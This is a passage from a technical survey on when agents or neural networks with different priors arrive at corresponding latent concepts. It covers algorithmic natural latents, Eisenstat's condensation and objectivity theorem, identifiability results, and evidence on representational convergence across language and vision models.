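No program can calculate K(x) for every string x. An agent can search for short descriptions and keep the best one so far, but in general it can't know whether a shorter one exists. So neither Alice nor Bob can confirm that a latent is natural. The theorem also places no limit on how long the translating program takes to run. The second step of the proof runs every program of a given length, which for a length of a million bits means 2^1,000,000 programs.

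Defenders of universal priors usually answer the problem of choosing a machine by saying that the effect of the choice fades as shared data accumulate. Two universal priors never differ by more than a constant factor, so they satisfy the condition for merging, and agents who use them expect their predictions to converge. Defenders usually answer the problem of computability by saying that real agents can use computable approximations, for example by limiting how long each program may run.

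Neth (2022) argued that these replies conflict. The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963:

1. Take any computable prior and ask it for the probability of the next bit.
2. Choose whichever bit it considers less likely, or either one if they are equally likely, and add that bit to the sequence.
3. Repeat this forever. The result is a computable sequence whose next bit the prior never predicts better than a coin toss would, so the prior must give the whole sequence a probability of zero.

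Every computable approximation therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. If they do, they don't satisfy the condition for merging, and an agent may have to give positive probability to their beliefs polarising instead. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would build an assumption about the world into a prior that was supposed to have none. So defenders can't guarantee convergence with a prior that a real agent could use.

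Neth argues that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, which counts against treating the uncomputable prior as the agent's real one and the approximation as just a tool for reporting it. Sterkenburg reaches a similar conclusion by considering how an approximation would work in practice. Predictions based on a universal prior can be approximated only in a weak sense, in which the estimates eventually converge but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. An agent that has to act must therefore decide when to stop approximating. If a computable rule makes that decision, the resulting predictor is no longer universal, and if no computable rule does, the agent cannot compute the predictor. Sterkenburg also notes that for any two universal predictors of the standard kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, so even the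 uncomputable version guarantees convergence only with probability 1.

The dilemma matters for latents because the time simulation takes depends on the same constant factor. Suppose Alice and Bob each allow a program a billion steps. A program that takes 900 million steps on Alice's machine may take several billion when Bob runs it through an interpreter, in which case he reaches his limit before seeing its output. If that program is the only short description of what two strings have in common, only Alice finds a natural latent. The gap between their latents can then be far larger than the length of the interpreter.

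A time limit can also break the chain rule, which the proof uses throughout. Let x be a random million-bit string, and let y be x scrambled by a function that is fast to compute but very slow to reverse. Describing y takes about a million bits, and so does describing the pair, since a program can print x and then scramble it. The chain rule then requires that describing x given y take almost no bits. This is true without a time limit, because a program can try every possible x, but with a time limit x may still take many bits. The reviewer who asked for existence proofs also wondered whether the theorem would carry over to some efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity, which were still unpublished.

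### Later algorithmic versions

Most later work in this area keeps the idea of compression but changes what the agents compress. *Algorithmic abstractions*, a short statement of a research programme, argues that if an AI system is a computation, then the abstractions within it are algorithms. It proposes compression as a starting definition of an abstraction.

*Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov condition*, posted in December 2025, drops the assumption that the agents have divided the world into the same observables. It treats each agent's whole world model as a function from sensory input to predictions or actions, and looks for the shortest joint description of several such functions. Suppose two agents recognise strawberries by the same process but draw different conclusions from the result. The shortest description of both models then has three parts, one for the recognition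 process and one for each agent's further reasoning, and their lengths add up to the joint complexity of the two models. The recognition process, which both models share, is the common concept. This definition allows the agents to make quite different predictions, so it bears more directly on disagreement than the string theorem does.

The condition on total length doesn't determine the shared part uniquely. We could move all of the first agent's further reasoning into the shared part and let the second agent ignore the extra output. The total would barely change, but the "shared" concept would include conclusions that only one agent draws. Like mediation, the condition needs a counterpart to redundancy before it can guarantee that two agents have the same concept.

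Other researchers avoid uncomputability by using computable upper bounds on complexity. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, minimise such bounds on data from several environments, in a setting where the usual assumptions for identifying causes do not hold. They find that causal structure can emerge from the compression. They study causal models, not translation between agents, but their use of several environments is relevant to Alice and Bob because a description that has to compress data from every environment at once gains little from a pattern found in only one.

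## Condensation: a second theory of when agents share concepts

A natural latent is a single variable, and often no single variable is enough. For example, if U, V and T are independent bits, the observables (U, V), (V, T) and (T, U) have a natural latent for each pair but none for all three. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published condensation, a theory that allows many latents, each attached to particular observables. Its main result, the objectivity theorem, gives conditions under which two agents who organise the same data in this way arrive at corresponding latents.

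### Notebooks and queries

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer them from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, a separate notebook on differential equations, tagged for both subjects, saves the clerk from fetching the same material twice when a visitor asks about both.

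In the probabilistic version, the questions become given variables X1, X2 and so on. They play the part of the observables, although they can also be variables that the agents already believe in but cannot see. The notebooks become latents. Let Y_B be the latent that contributes to the set B of given variables, so that Y_12 contributes to X1 and X2. Each given variable must be a function of the latents that contribute to it. The conditioned score for a query about a set A of given variables is

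score(A) = the sum of H(Y_B | Y_⊋B) over every set B that overlaps A,

where Y_⊋B stands for all the latents whose sets contain B and at least one more variable. The score conditions on these because a clerk who fetches Y_B always fetches them too, and can use them to read it.

The fetched latents determine the variables in the query, so the score is at least H(X_A), the entropy of those variables. If it equals H(X_A) for every query, the latents are a perfect condensation. Ordinary compression minimises only the score for the query that contains every variable.

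### Three words

In *elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives an example with three given variables. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then drawn independently, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word. The table shows how many bits several arrangements require.

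| Arrangement | Any one word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word in its own latent | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic attached to all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic attached to words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Everything in one latent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the third row, with the topic attached to all three words, is perfect. In the fourth row, the latent for word 1 has to include its own copy of the topic, so anyone who asks about words 1 and 2 has to read the topic twice. The last row is as good as the third for someone who wants all the data, but someone who asks about one word has to read twice as much as necessary.

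Perfect condensations can still differ in their individual latents. Suppose Alice records the choice of word as 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw", while Bob uses 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Both schemes get a perfect score. Bob's bit alone gives no information about Alice's, but anyone who also knows the topic can convert one into the other. A theorem about agreement therefore has to match each latent together with the latents above it (those with larger sets).

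### The objectivity theorem

For perfect condensations, the theorem is exact. An agent's collection for a set A of given variables consists of all the agent's latents that contribute to every variable in A. Alice's collection determines Bob's, and vice versa. In the example, each agent's collection contains only the topic when A is all three words, and contains the topic and the choice of word 1 when A is word 1 alone.

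The approximate version is Theorem 6.8 in Eisenstat's paper. Choose groups B1 to Bk of given variables, and let Y* be Bob's latents that contribute to at least one variable in every group. For any latent or collection of latents Z of Alice's,

H(Z | Y*) ≤ H(Z | X_B1) + … + H(Z | X_Bk) + J2 + … + Jk.

The first k terms are reconstruction errors, which measure how uncertain Z remains given each group. The J terms measure how far Bob's latents depart from independence. J2, for example, is the mutual information between his latents for B1 and those for B2, given the latents that contribute to both groups.

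The proof applies the three-error inequality repeatedly:

1. Bob's latents for B1 determine the variables in that group, so they leave at most H(Z | X_B1) bits of uncertainty about Z. The same is true for B2.
2. Both collections therefore nearly determine Z. If they are independent given the latents they have in common, those common latents must nearly determine Z too. The error is at most the two reconstruction errors plus J2.
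3. Combining these common latents with the latents for B3 adds another reconstruction error and J3, and so on up to Bk.

With two given variables and one in each group, this is the same bound as in the translation theorem. As in that theorem, Alice's latents must be recoverable from the data, while Bob's must satisfy the independence conditions.

The choice of groups involves a trade-off between how tight the bound is and how specific it is. Suppose each word has a 1% chance of coming from the wrong topic, so one word leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the topic. If Bob's latents satisfy the independence conditions exactly, putting each word in its own group gives a bound of 0.24 bits, using only his latent for all three words. Grouping words 2 and 3 together and leaving word 1 on its own lowers the bound to 0.10 bits, because two words determine the topic better than one. However, Y*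 then also includes Bob's latents for words 1 and 2 and for words 1 and 3, so the bound is less specific about where in his model the topic is.

### Compared with natural latents

Any natural latent Λ can be turned into a condensation by attaching it to all the observables and giving each observable a latent of its own. The amount by which the score for a query exceeds the minimum is then

H(Λ | X_A) + the dependence among the observables in A that remains given Λ.

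These are the redundancy and mediation errors, so if each is at most ε, every score is within 2ε of its minimum.

The converse is weaker. For any group of given variables in a good condensation, the latents that contribute to at least two of them jointly mediate between them. But recovering these latents may take all but one of the variables in the group, so they are only guaranteed to satisfy the weaker redundancy condition used in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*. These latents form a natural latent in the full sense if nearly all their information is in latents that contribute to the whole group.

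The three observables made from U, V and T show the difference. They have a perfect condensation, in which V contributes to the first two observables, T to the last two, and U to the first and third. Any two observables determine all three bits, but no single one does. The objectivity theorem can match the agents' latents for each pair, but the translation theorem has no latent to match for all three together.

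The translation theorem matches one of Alice's latents with one of Bob's. The objectivity theorem matches a collection of her latents with a collection of his for every set of given variables, so there are up to seven collections for three variables and 1,023 for ten, though many may be empty or identical. The translation theorem for two natural latents is a special case of the objectivity theorem. When each agent's natural latent is attached to all the observables, no latent is above it, so the matched collections contain only the natural latents.

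Condensation is less demanding than natural latents in one respect, since no latent has to be recoverable from every observable. It is more demanding in that the latents must account for all the data, including the noise in each observable, and the independence conditions apply to the whole hierarchy.

A good condensation doesn't always exist. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent random bits, and X3 is a checksum that shows whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so a latent that can be recovered from either one alone must be constant. Each bit therefore needs its own latent. The latents total three bits, although the data contain only two bits of information. With million-bit strings, the excess is a million bits. Demski traces this kind of failure to negative interaction information, which occurs when learning one variable makes two others more dependent.

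### Varieties of objectivity

Perfect condensation requires a latent to be recoverable from any single variable it contributes to. This suits clustered data, where one point gives a fairly good estimate of the centre of its cluster, but one coin flip says little about the coin's bias. In 2026, Eisenstat proposed a looser standard called almost perfect condensation. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a post from the Iliad fellowship, summarises its three conditions:

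- The number of latents is limited.
- For each latent, any set that includes more than k of the variables it contributes to is enough to recover it, and the latents above it, to within ε bits.
- Two collections of latents are independent, to within ε bits, given the latents they share. Each collection must include every latent above any of its members.

The strength of the agreement depends on whether latents are well separated, which roughly means that any two contribute to substantially different sets of variables. Eisenstat describes three cases, although the full theorems are not yet published. If both agents' latents are well separated, they match one to one. If only Bob's are, Alice's latents divide into groups that each correspond to one of Bob's. If neither agent's latents are well separated, each latent is still determined by a small number of the other agent's latents.

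A random walk shows why two agents' latents may not match one to one. The given variables are the positions after each of 1,000 steps, where each step is one unit up or down. Alice divides the walk at step 500 and uses that position as her first latent, then divides each half again. Bob does the same but makes his first division at step 480. Both hierarchies satisfy the independence conditions exactly, because the future of a walk depends on its past only through the present position. Knowing Bob's first latent reduces the typical uncertainty about Alice's from about 22 units to 4.5. If he also has a latent for step 520, knowing both reduces it to about 3.2. Alice's latent therefore corresponds to several of Bob's but is not the same variable as any of them.

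The number of variables can also be a poor measure of how informative they are. If a latent describes the shape of a coloured region, ten neighbouring points reveal less about it than ten scattered points. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a relation that specifies when one set of points adequately covers another. The agreement would then depend on this relation, which Eisenstat would prefer to be approximately unique.

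Objects at similar scales present a further problem. We might want one latent for the position of a tree and another for the position of one of its branches. To recover the tree's position accurately, we may need to look at the branch, but if the latents are well separated, we should be able to recover it without the branch. This conflict disappears when the tree is much larger than the branch, but many physical systems have structure at every scale.

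The new conditions are also less closely connected to compression. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* splits the excess in the conditioned score into two parts: the dependence among the latents that the hierarchy doesn't explain, and the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains once the queried variables are known. A small excess on every query implies the second and third conditions above, but the converse needs a stronger recovery condition. For example, suppose the given variables are 1,000 flips of one coin, and the top latent is the coin's bias, rounded to one of 16 equally likely values. Several hundred flips give a good estimate of the bias. But a query about one flip must retrieve all 4 bits of the bias, for a total of about 4.7 bits, when the flip has an entropy of only 1 bit.

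### Scores for language models

Kirchner computed condensation scores for features extracted from small language models. The main comparison was between sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity using features that are mostly inactive, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the score of the true concepts. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature was "once upon a time there was a".

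Principal component analysis did better than the autoencoder when the shared concept was which of 50 possible words had appeared earlier in a prompt. The autoencoder used its features to identify individual words, while principal component analysis divided the whole list into broad groups. With only four yes-or-no features available, the broad groups conveyed more of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word.

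These results show that the score responds to how well a representation suits the data. Kirchner acknowledges that they don't test the objectivity theorem. A direct test would train two autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether their features, and the variables those features contribute to, correspond as the theorem predicts.

### When the agents' probabilities differ

Like Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem, the objectivity theorem requires the two agents to have the same distribution over the given variables, because each proof combines the agents' models into one joint distribution.

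The entropies in the theorem come from one distribution, though two remarks in Demski's accounts could suggest otherwise. Demski (2026), in *condensation and relevance*, says that the agents have to agree that the given variables exist, but not on every question about them. That describes the theory's aim rather than the theorem. *Condensation* also says that the prior doesn't matter in the ideal case, but it means the prior over which questions visitors will ask. A perfect condensation answers every set of questions using as little information as possible, so it makes no difference which sets are common.

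Agents with different priors can still reach some agreement when their condensations are perfect. Suppose Alice considers the two topics equally likely, while Bob gives animals a probability of 90% and expects cats more often than dogs. Each can still determine the topic from any word, and each considers the words independent given the topic. Their collections of latents match exactly because Alice and Bob consider the same combinations of words possible.

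If they don't, translation may work in only one direction. Suppose Bob is certain that word 2 always repeats word 1. His perfect condensation has a latent for the word choice that those two positions share. Alice's topic is still a function of his latents. But Alice expects the first two words to differ half the time when they have the same topic, so under her prior no single word choice can be recovered from both positions.

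The tiny-mixtures counterexample also applies to approximate condensation, because every good natural latent gives a good condensation. Alice expects the channel to copy, so she attaches the million-bit message to both strings. Bob expects it to scramble, so he has no shared latent and gives each string its own. Both have nearly minimal scores on every query by their own predictions, so good scores alone don't guarantee that their shared latents correspond.

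If Bob's latents satisfy the independence conditions exactly under his own distribution Q, then by the factorization transfer rule, each J term is at most D(P‖Q) under Alice's distribution P. With k groups, the disagreement therefore adds at most (k − 1) × D(P‖Q) bits to the bound. In the three-word example, a divergence of 0.05 bits would add at most 0.1 bits. This result doesn't apply to Bob's latents in the channel example, because they fall slightly short of exact independence.

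Eisenstat's varieties of objectivity relax what the latents must satisfy but keep a single distribution over the given variables, so they don't fill this gap. In a September talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) presents the uniqueness theorem as a step towards explaining why different neural networks learn representations that correspond to each other and to human concepts. Separately trained networks rarely make identical predictions, so this explanation would also need a version of the theorem that allows some disagreement.

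Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it implies that there is one correct way to represent the world, and prefers to look for what agents have in common without assuming this. Demski points out that condensation as it stands doesn't reflect that preference, since its theorems also give conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to translation.

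An algorithmic version replaces the given variables with particular strings and entropies with program lengths. As with the Solomonoff version of natural latents, the tiny-mixtures counterexample no longer applies once both agents have seen the strings. Researchers have worked through the agreement proof for particular arrangements of latents, but not yet in general. If the agents use different universal machines, each reconstruction term may also need an interpreter, so the added program length grows with the number of groups. A natural latent over two strings needs an interpreter at most twice.

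This version also has trouble with very small given strings. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of a long string of random bits, 70% of which are ones. A good description should have one latent for the 70% figure and a small latent for each bit. But a latent for a single bit can't be shorter than one bit, so the latents for 1,000 bits take at least 1,000 bits, while the best compression takes about 881. Knowing the 70% figure therefore doesn't shorten the description unless the given strings are blocks of many bits.

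As a remedy, Eisenstat proposes that the top latent supply a probability distribution over the others, which would then be scored by their improbability instead of their length. If the probability of a one were set at 70%, each one would add 0.51 bits to the score and each zero 1.74. An agent's probabilities would become part of the top latent, and a poor choice would raise the score. Data that score 881 bits at 70% would score 1,000 bits for an agent who stayed at 50%. Two agents with the same long string would both have reason to adopt a probability close to 70%, whatever they had expected beforehand.

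## Identifiability: when fitted models with the same predictions share their latents

Natural latents and condensation place conditions on the latents themselves. Statisticians studying identifiability usually restrict the whole model instead. They fix a class of models and call it identifiable up to a set of transformations if any two models in the class that give the same distribution over the observables have latents related by one of those transformations.

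Alice tracks a coin's chance of heads and Carol tracks its chance of tails, and both of their models assume that the coin has a fixed bias. In this class of models, an agent's predictions for an infinite sequence of flips determine its prior over the bias, so two models with the same predictions can differ only in how they label the bias. If we add Bob's urn model, the class is no longer identifiable, because the urn's contents at the pause are not a relabelling of the bias.

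### Two abilities and two exam scores

Wentworth and Lorell mention factor models in psychology as a case where researchers need a principled way to choose latents. Suppose Alice explains two exam scores by a verbal ability V and a mathematical ability M, which are independent and follow the standard bell curve:

X1 = 2V + M and X2 = V + 2M.

Bob explains the same scores by a general ability G = (V + M)/√2 and a leaning towards words T = (V − M)/√2. In his terms, X1 = (3G + T)/√2 and X2 = (3G − T)/√2. Like V and M, G and T are independent and follow the standard bell curve, so Bob's model has the same form as Alice's and makes the same predictions. The same is true for any other rotation of the two factors. Each agent can compute the other's pair of factors from their own, but no single factor of Bob's matches one of Alice's. Knowing G, for example, gives only half a bit of information about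 V and leaves half of V's variance unexplained.

Now suppose V and M are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square, and Bob's G and T measure position along its diagonals. When G is at its maximum, the point is at a corner and T must be 0. When G is 0, T can be anything from −√2 to √2. So G and T are no longer independent, and Bob can't use them in a model that requires independent factors. They were independent in the Gaussian case because rotating the joint distribution of V and M left it unchanged.

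Independent component analysis uses this idea to recover hidden sources from their mixtures. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, credit Comon with proving in 1994 that linear mixtures of independent sources are identifiable under mild assumptions, mainly that the sources are not Gaussian. The mixtures then determine the sources except for their order, signs and scale.

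### Restricting the class instead of the latent

Alice's V is far from being a natural latent. Redundancy fails because a score of 0 on the first exam is compatible with any V from −0.5 to 0.5. V also doesn't mediate between the scores, because both depend on M as well. The translation theorem therefore guarantees nothing about V. For example, Bob might use the first score as his latent, which would leave V uncertain.

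Identifiability theory excludes this Bob's model from the class it considers, because his latent is not a pair of independent sources behind a linear mixture. This restriction rules out the many latents that fit the data equally well by limiting which models Bob may have, whereas redundancy rules them out by limiting what Alice's latent may contain.

The two approaches therefore make different assumptions about Bob. Wentworth and Lorell require him to make the same predictions as Alice, divide the data in the same way and have a latent that mediates. Identifiability also requires the same predictions, but Bob's model must share the form of Alice's, down to how many sources there are and how they combine. Sharing the form makes it possible to match latents that no single observable reveals. Alice can check from her own model whether her latent is natural, but not whether Bob's model belongs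 to the same class as hers, and agents with different priors may well use different classes.

### Models that are slightly wrong

No real mixture is exactly linear, so a result that held only for perfectly linear mixtures would be of little use. Buchholz and Schölkopf studied data of the form

x = As + ηh(s),

where s is the vector of sources, A is the linear mixture, h is a nonlinear distortion and η sets its size. To score a reconstruction, they pair each true source with a reconstructed one in the best possible way and average the sizes of the correlations. A perfect score is 1. They proved that, for small enough η, a standard method can score at least 1 − Cη², where C depends on the sources and the mixture. Halving the distortion thus cuts the guaranteed shortfall to a quarter. The theorem does not give C as a number, so it can't tell us how well the method does at any particular level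 of distortion.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that even non-Gaussian sources are not identifiable if the mixture can be any smooth invertible function. One way to restore identifiability is to allow only local isometries, which preserve small distances, as bending a sheet of paper does. Buchholz and Schölkopf showed that this result still holds if the function stretches distances a little. But the guarantee covers only the reconstruction of the sources that involves the least stretching, which is hard to find in practice, and other reconstructions that fit the same data may be badly wrong. For Alice and Bob to agree, they must both prefer the least stretched reconstruction, which amounts to sharing part of a prior.

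Other identifiability results fail under the slightest error. For example, mixtures built from flat pieces can determine Gaussian sources up to a linear transformation. But with enough pieces they can also approximate any continuous mixture, including one that scrambles the sources without changing the distribution of the data. Buchholz and Schölkopf built such a case by rotating each point of a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud about the centre, through an angle that depended on its distance from the centre. This leaves the distribution of the cloud unchanged. They then started a neural network at the correct answer and trained it on the data. Training moved the network from that answer to a simple rotation, because the correct answer fit the data hardly any better.

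All this work assumes that the two models agree exactly on the distribution of the data, and allows only the assumption about the class to be slightly wrong. Covering agents whose predictions differ requires another kind of result.

### Close predictions, different embeddings

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied such agents in a class that includes language models like GPT-2. A model in this class turns its input x, such as the text so far, into a vector f(x) called an embedding. It also has a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible output y, such as the next word. It predicts

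p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over every possible output y′. The embedding is an exact mediator between the input and the output, because the prediction depends on the input only through f(x). It is far from redundant, since the next word alone reveals little about it.

If two such models make identical predictions, their embeddings are related by an invertible linear map. The argument is short:

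1. Pick a reference output y₀. The sum in the formula cancels from the ratio of two probabilities, so log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)].
2. Both models give the same value on the left, so they must give the same value on the right.
3. With as many outputs as the embedding has dimensions, this becomes a system of linear equations. If the unembeddings point in enough different directions, we can solve it to get f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every input.

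Here the model class makes the latents identifiable without requiring redundancy. The condition on directions is easy to meet when there are many more outputs than dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 possible outputs and embeddings with at most a few thousand dimensions.

Nielsen and colleagues then proved that the conclusion can fail completely when the predictions are close but not identical. For example, a classifier might sort images into labels such as "truck", "ship" and "horse", and embed the images for each label in a separate cluster around a circle. A second classifier arranges the same clusters in a different order. Both assign each image to the same label, but they differ in which wrong label gets the next-highest probability. Lengthening the unembedding vectors shrinks the probabilities of the wrong labels towards zero in both classifiers. The KL divergence between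 their predictions shrinks too, but the embeddings don't change.

The table shows results from a simulation of this construction. Linear similarity is the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when each embedding is a linear function of the other and 0 when there is no linear relation. The last column gives a distance that Nielsen and colleagues proposed in place of the KL divergence.

| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Linear similarity | New distance |
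|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.0006 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 | 1.32 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.32 |

As in the tiny-mixtures counterexample, the disagreement lies in events that barely affect the KL divergence and that the agents nearly ignore. But the two classifiers are also close by other measures. In the last row, the total variation distance between their predictions is below 0.01, so switching to total variation would not help here, although it reduced the problem for natural latents.

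The failure is also limited to linear maps. In the circle example, a nonlinear function that moves each cluster to its new place computes one embedding from the other, so the embeddings are equivalent latents in the sense of the translation theorem. But concepts that people read off one embedding with a straight line, such as a line separating vehicles from animals, may not carry over to the other.

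### Distances that do protect the embeddings

The new distance compares log-probabilities instead of probabilities. Roughly, it puts each label's log-probabilities on a common scale, measures how much the difference between the two models varies, and takes the worst case. A disagreement over whether "ship" has probability one in a million or one in a billion therefore counts in full. Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the embeddings, which ranges from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand.

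Real classifiers did not come close to that. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55. The distance between them on the paper's new measure was about 1.55, which gives a bound of 6.2, uninformative on a scale that ends at 1. The pair shows that models can perform about equally well while making rather different predictions. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, too large for the pair to illustrate the theorem about small KL divergence.

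A second experiment was more encouraging. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256, on an artificial task with points in a plane. They trained each width from twenty random starting points and kept the networks with over 90% accuracy. The wider networks' predictions were closer to one another under the new distance, and their embeddings were more similar.

In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure, the root-mean-square difference between the models' logits, which are the scores f(x)·g(y) that the formula turns into probabilities. They proved that a small logit distance guarantees high linear similarity, provided the logits vary enough in every direction the embedding uses. They also showed that a small enough KL divergence gives the same guarantee if neither model gives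 any output a probability below τ, because the squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible outputs, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so that factor is at least 23 million and the KL divergence would have to be minute for the guarantee to be useful.

The difference matters when engineers train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by minimising the KL divergence between their predictions. Nielsen and colleagues compared such students with others trained to match the teacher's logits:

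- On an artificial dataset, every student reached 99.9% accuracy. Linear similarity to the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students.
- On photographs in 100 categories, the figures were 0.52 and about 0.77.
- On bird images, the researchers tried to read attributes such as crest colour from the embeddings with a linear classifier. With the KL students this worked barely better than guessing among the 33 attributes. With the better-documented kind of logit student it came within 17 percentage points of the teacher.

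On the artificial dataset and the bird images, the logit students were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of their advantage may come from a better fit.

A logit distance is a demanding standard for agents with different priors, because they would have to agree on the probabilities of unlikely outcomes, where data are scarcest and priors matter most.

### Separately trained networks

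Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence from neural networks, including *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from images or from text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the paper's main test, which used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, Huh and colleagues found the 10 other images that a vision model placed closest. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured the overlap between the two sets. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

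By 2026, supporters and critics interpreted the evidence for convergence very differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls that evidence "overwhelming" but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. Several other papers that year examined how much of the networks' agreement was real.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that two unrelated networks can look similar merely because they are large. Wide networks have higher chance similarity, and deep ones have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times and measured how far the similarity for the true pairing exceeded that for the shuffled ones. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between similarity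 and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a global measure, which compares the similarities between all the images at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances.

Koepke and colleagues questioned even this. In a set of only 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbours may be quite unlike it because the set contains nothing closer. When they expanded the set to 15 million, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Some fall is unavoidable, since picking the 10 nearest neighbours from a larger collection requires finer distinctions. But two vision models, or two language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between images and text stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% instead of the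 nearest 10. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words.

Two later papers defended parts of the original claim. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, and compared which pairs each model linked. The overlap in links rose with model size even after Gröger and colleagues' correction, but the trend flattened as the comparison required link lengths to match more exactly. The paper presents this as evidence of global agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.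 It also found that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match among many layers. When fixed layers were compared instead, the global measure still rose with the size of the language model. The paper therefore treats global convergence as an open question.

None of these measures tests translation directly. If we multiply one coordinate of a language model's embedding by 100 and divide the same coordinate of every unembedding by 100, the predictions don't change, but many texts may get new nearest neighbours. Two models with identical predictions and embeddings that translate perfectly could therefore score badly on neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simple linear network, the training procedure determines whether distances agree across runs, because the last layer can undo any invertible map applied before it. Some of their predictions failed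 for trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Shared training data

The strongest agreement is between networks that learned from the same kind of data. For example, six language models from different families ranked the similarities between captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Such models also tend to have been trained on much of the same text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

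Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by training pairs of small networks on datasets with a controlled overlap. For both image classifiers and small language models, similarity rose steadily with the share of examples the two networks had in common. In a separate experiment, they gave both networks the same images, each showing a coloured shape and a digit, and varied which features the labels referred to. Similarity rose as the tasks became more alike. Both factors therefore contribute, although the networks in each pair had the same architecture and were far smaller than commercial models.

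Even the pairs of models with no examples in common drew their examples from the same source. They were like two agents who watch separate runs of flips of the same coin. Each agent sees enough flips to learn the bias, so their agreement is little evidence of how they would have fared with less informative data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) says that complete independence of training data is "unattainable" for the largest models. Its comparisons between images and text, between models with very different training sets, and with untrained networks, whose similarity was near zero, offer some reassurance. The results for untrained networks show that architecture alone does not produce the agreement, but they can't separate the effect of a common world from that of common data.

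A network's closest equivalent to a prior is the set of factors that shape how it generalises before it sees any data, such as its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Training two networks heavily on the same data tends to bring their predictions together, much as seeing the same flips does for Alice and Bob. Agreement between two such networks is therefore stronger evidence about agents whose priors the data have largely overridden than about agents who still disagree.

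A more direct test would be to train networks with different architectures and procedures on one fixed dataset, then measure both the distance between their predictions and how well each embedding translates into the other. The test inputs would need to include some that the training data barely cover, because differences between priors should matter most there. Nielsen and colleagues came closest in their experiment on network width, where they measured both predictions and embeddings. But their task had only two input dimensions, and the networks they compared at each width differed only in their random starting points.

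## What robustness to prior disagreement would show about objectivity

If agents with very different priors turned out to have equivalent latents, many people would call the shared concept objective. They could mean any of three things:

- These particular agents share the concept.
- Every agent whose prior belongs to some stated class would share it.
- The concept marks a feature of the world that would exist whatever anyone believed.

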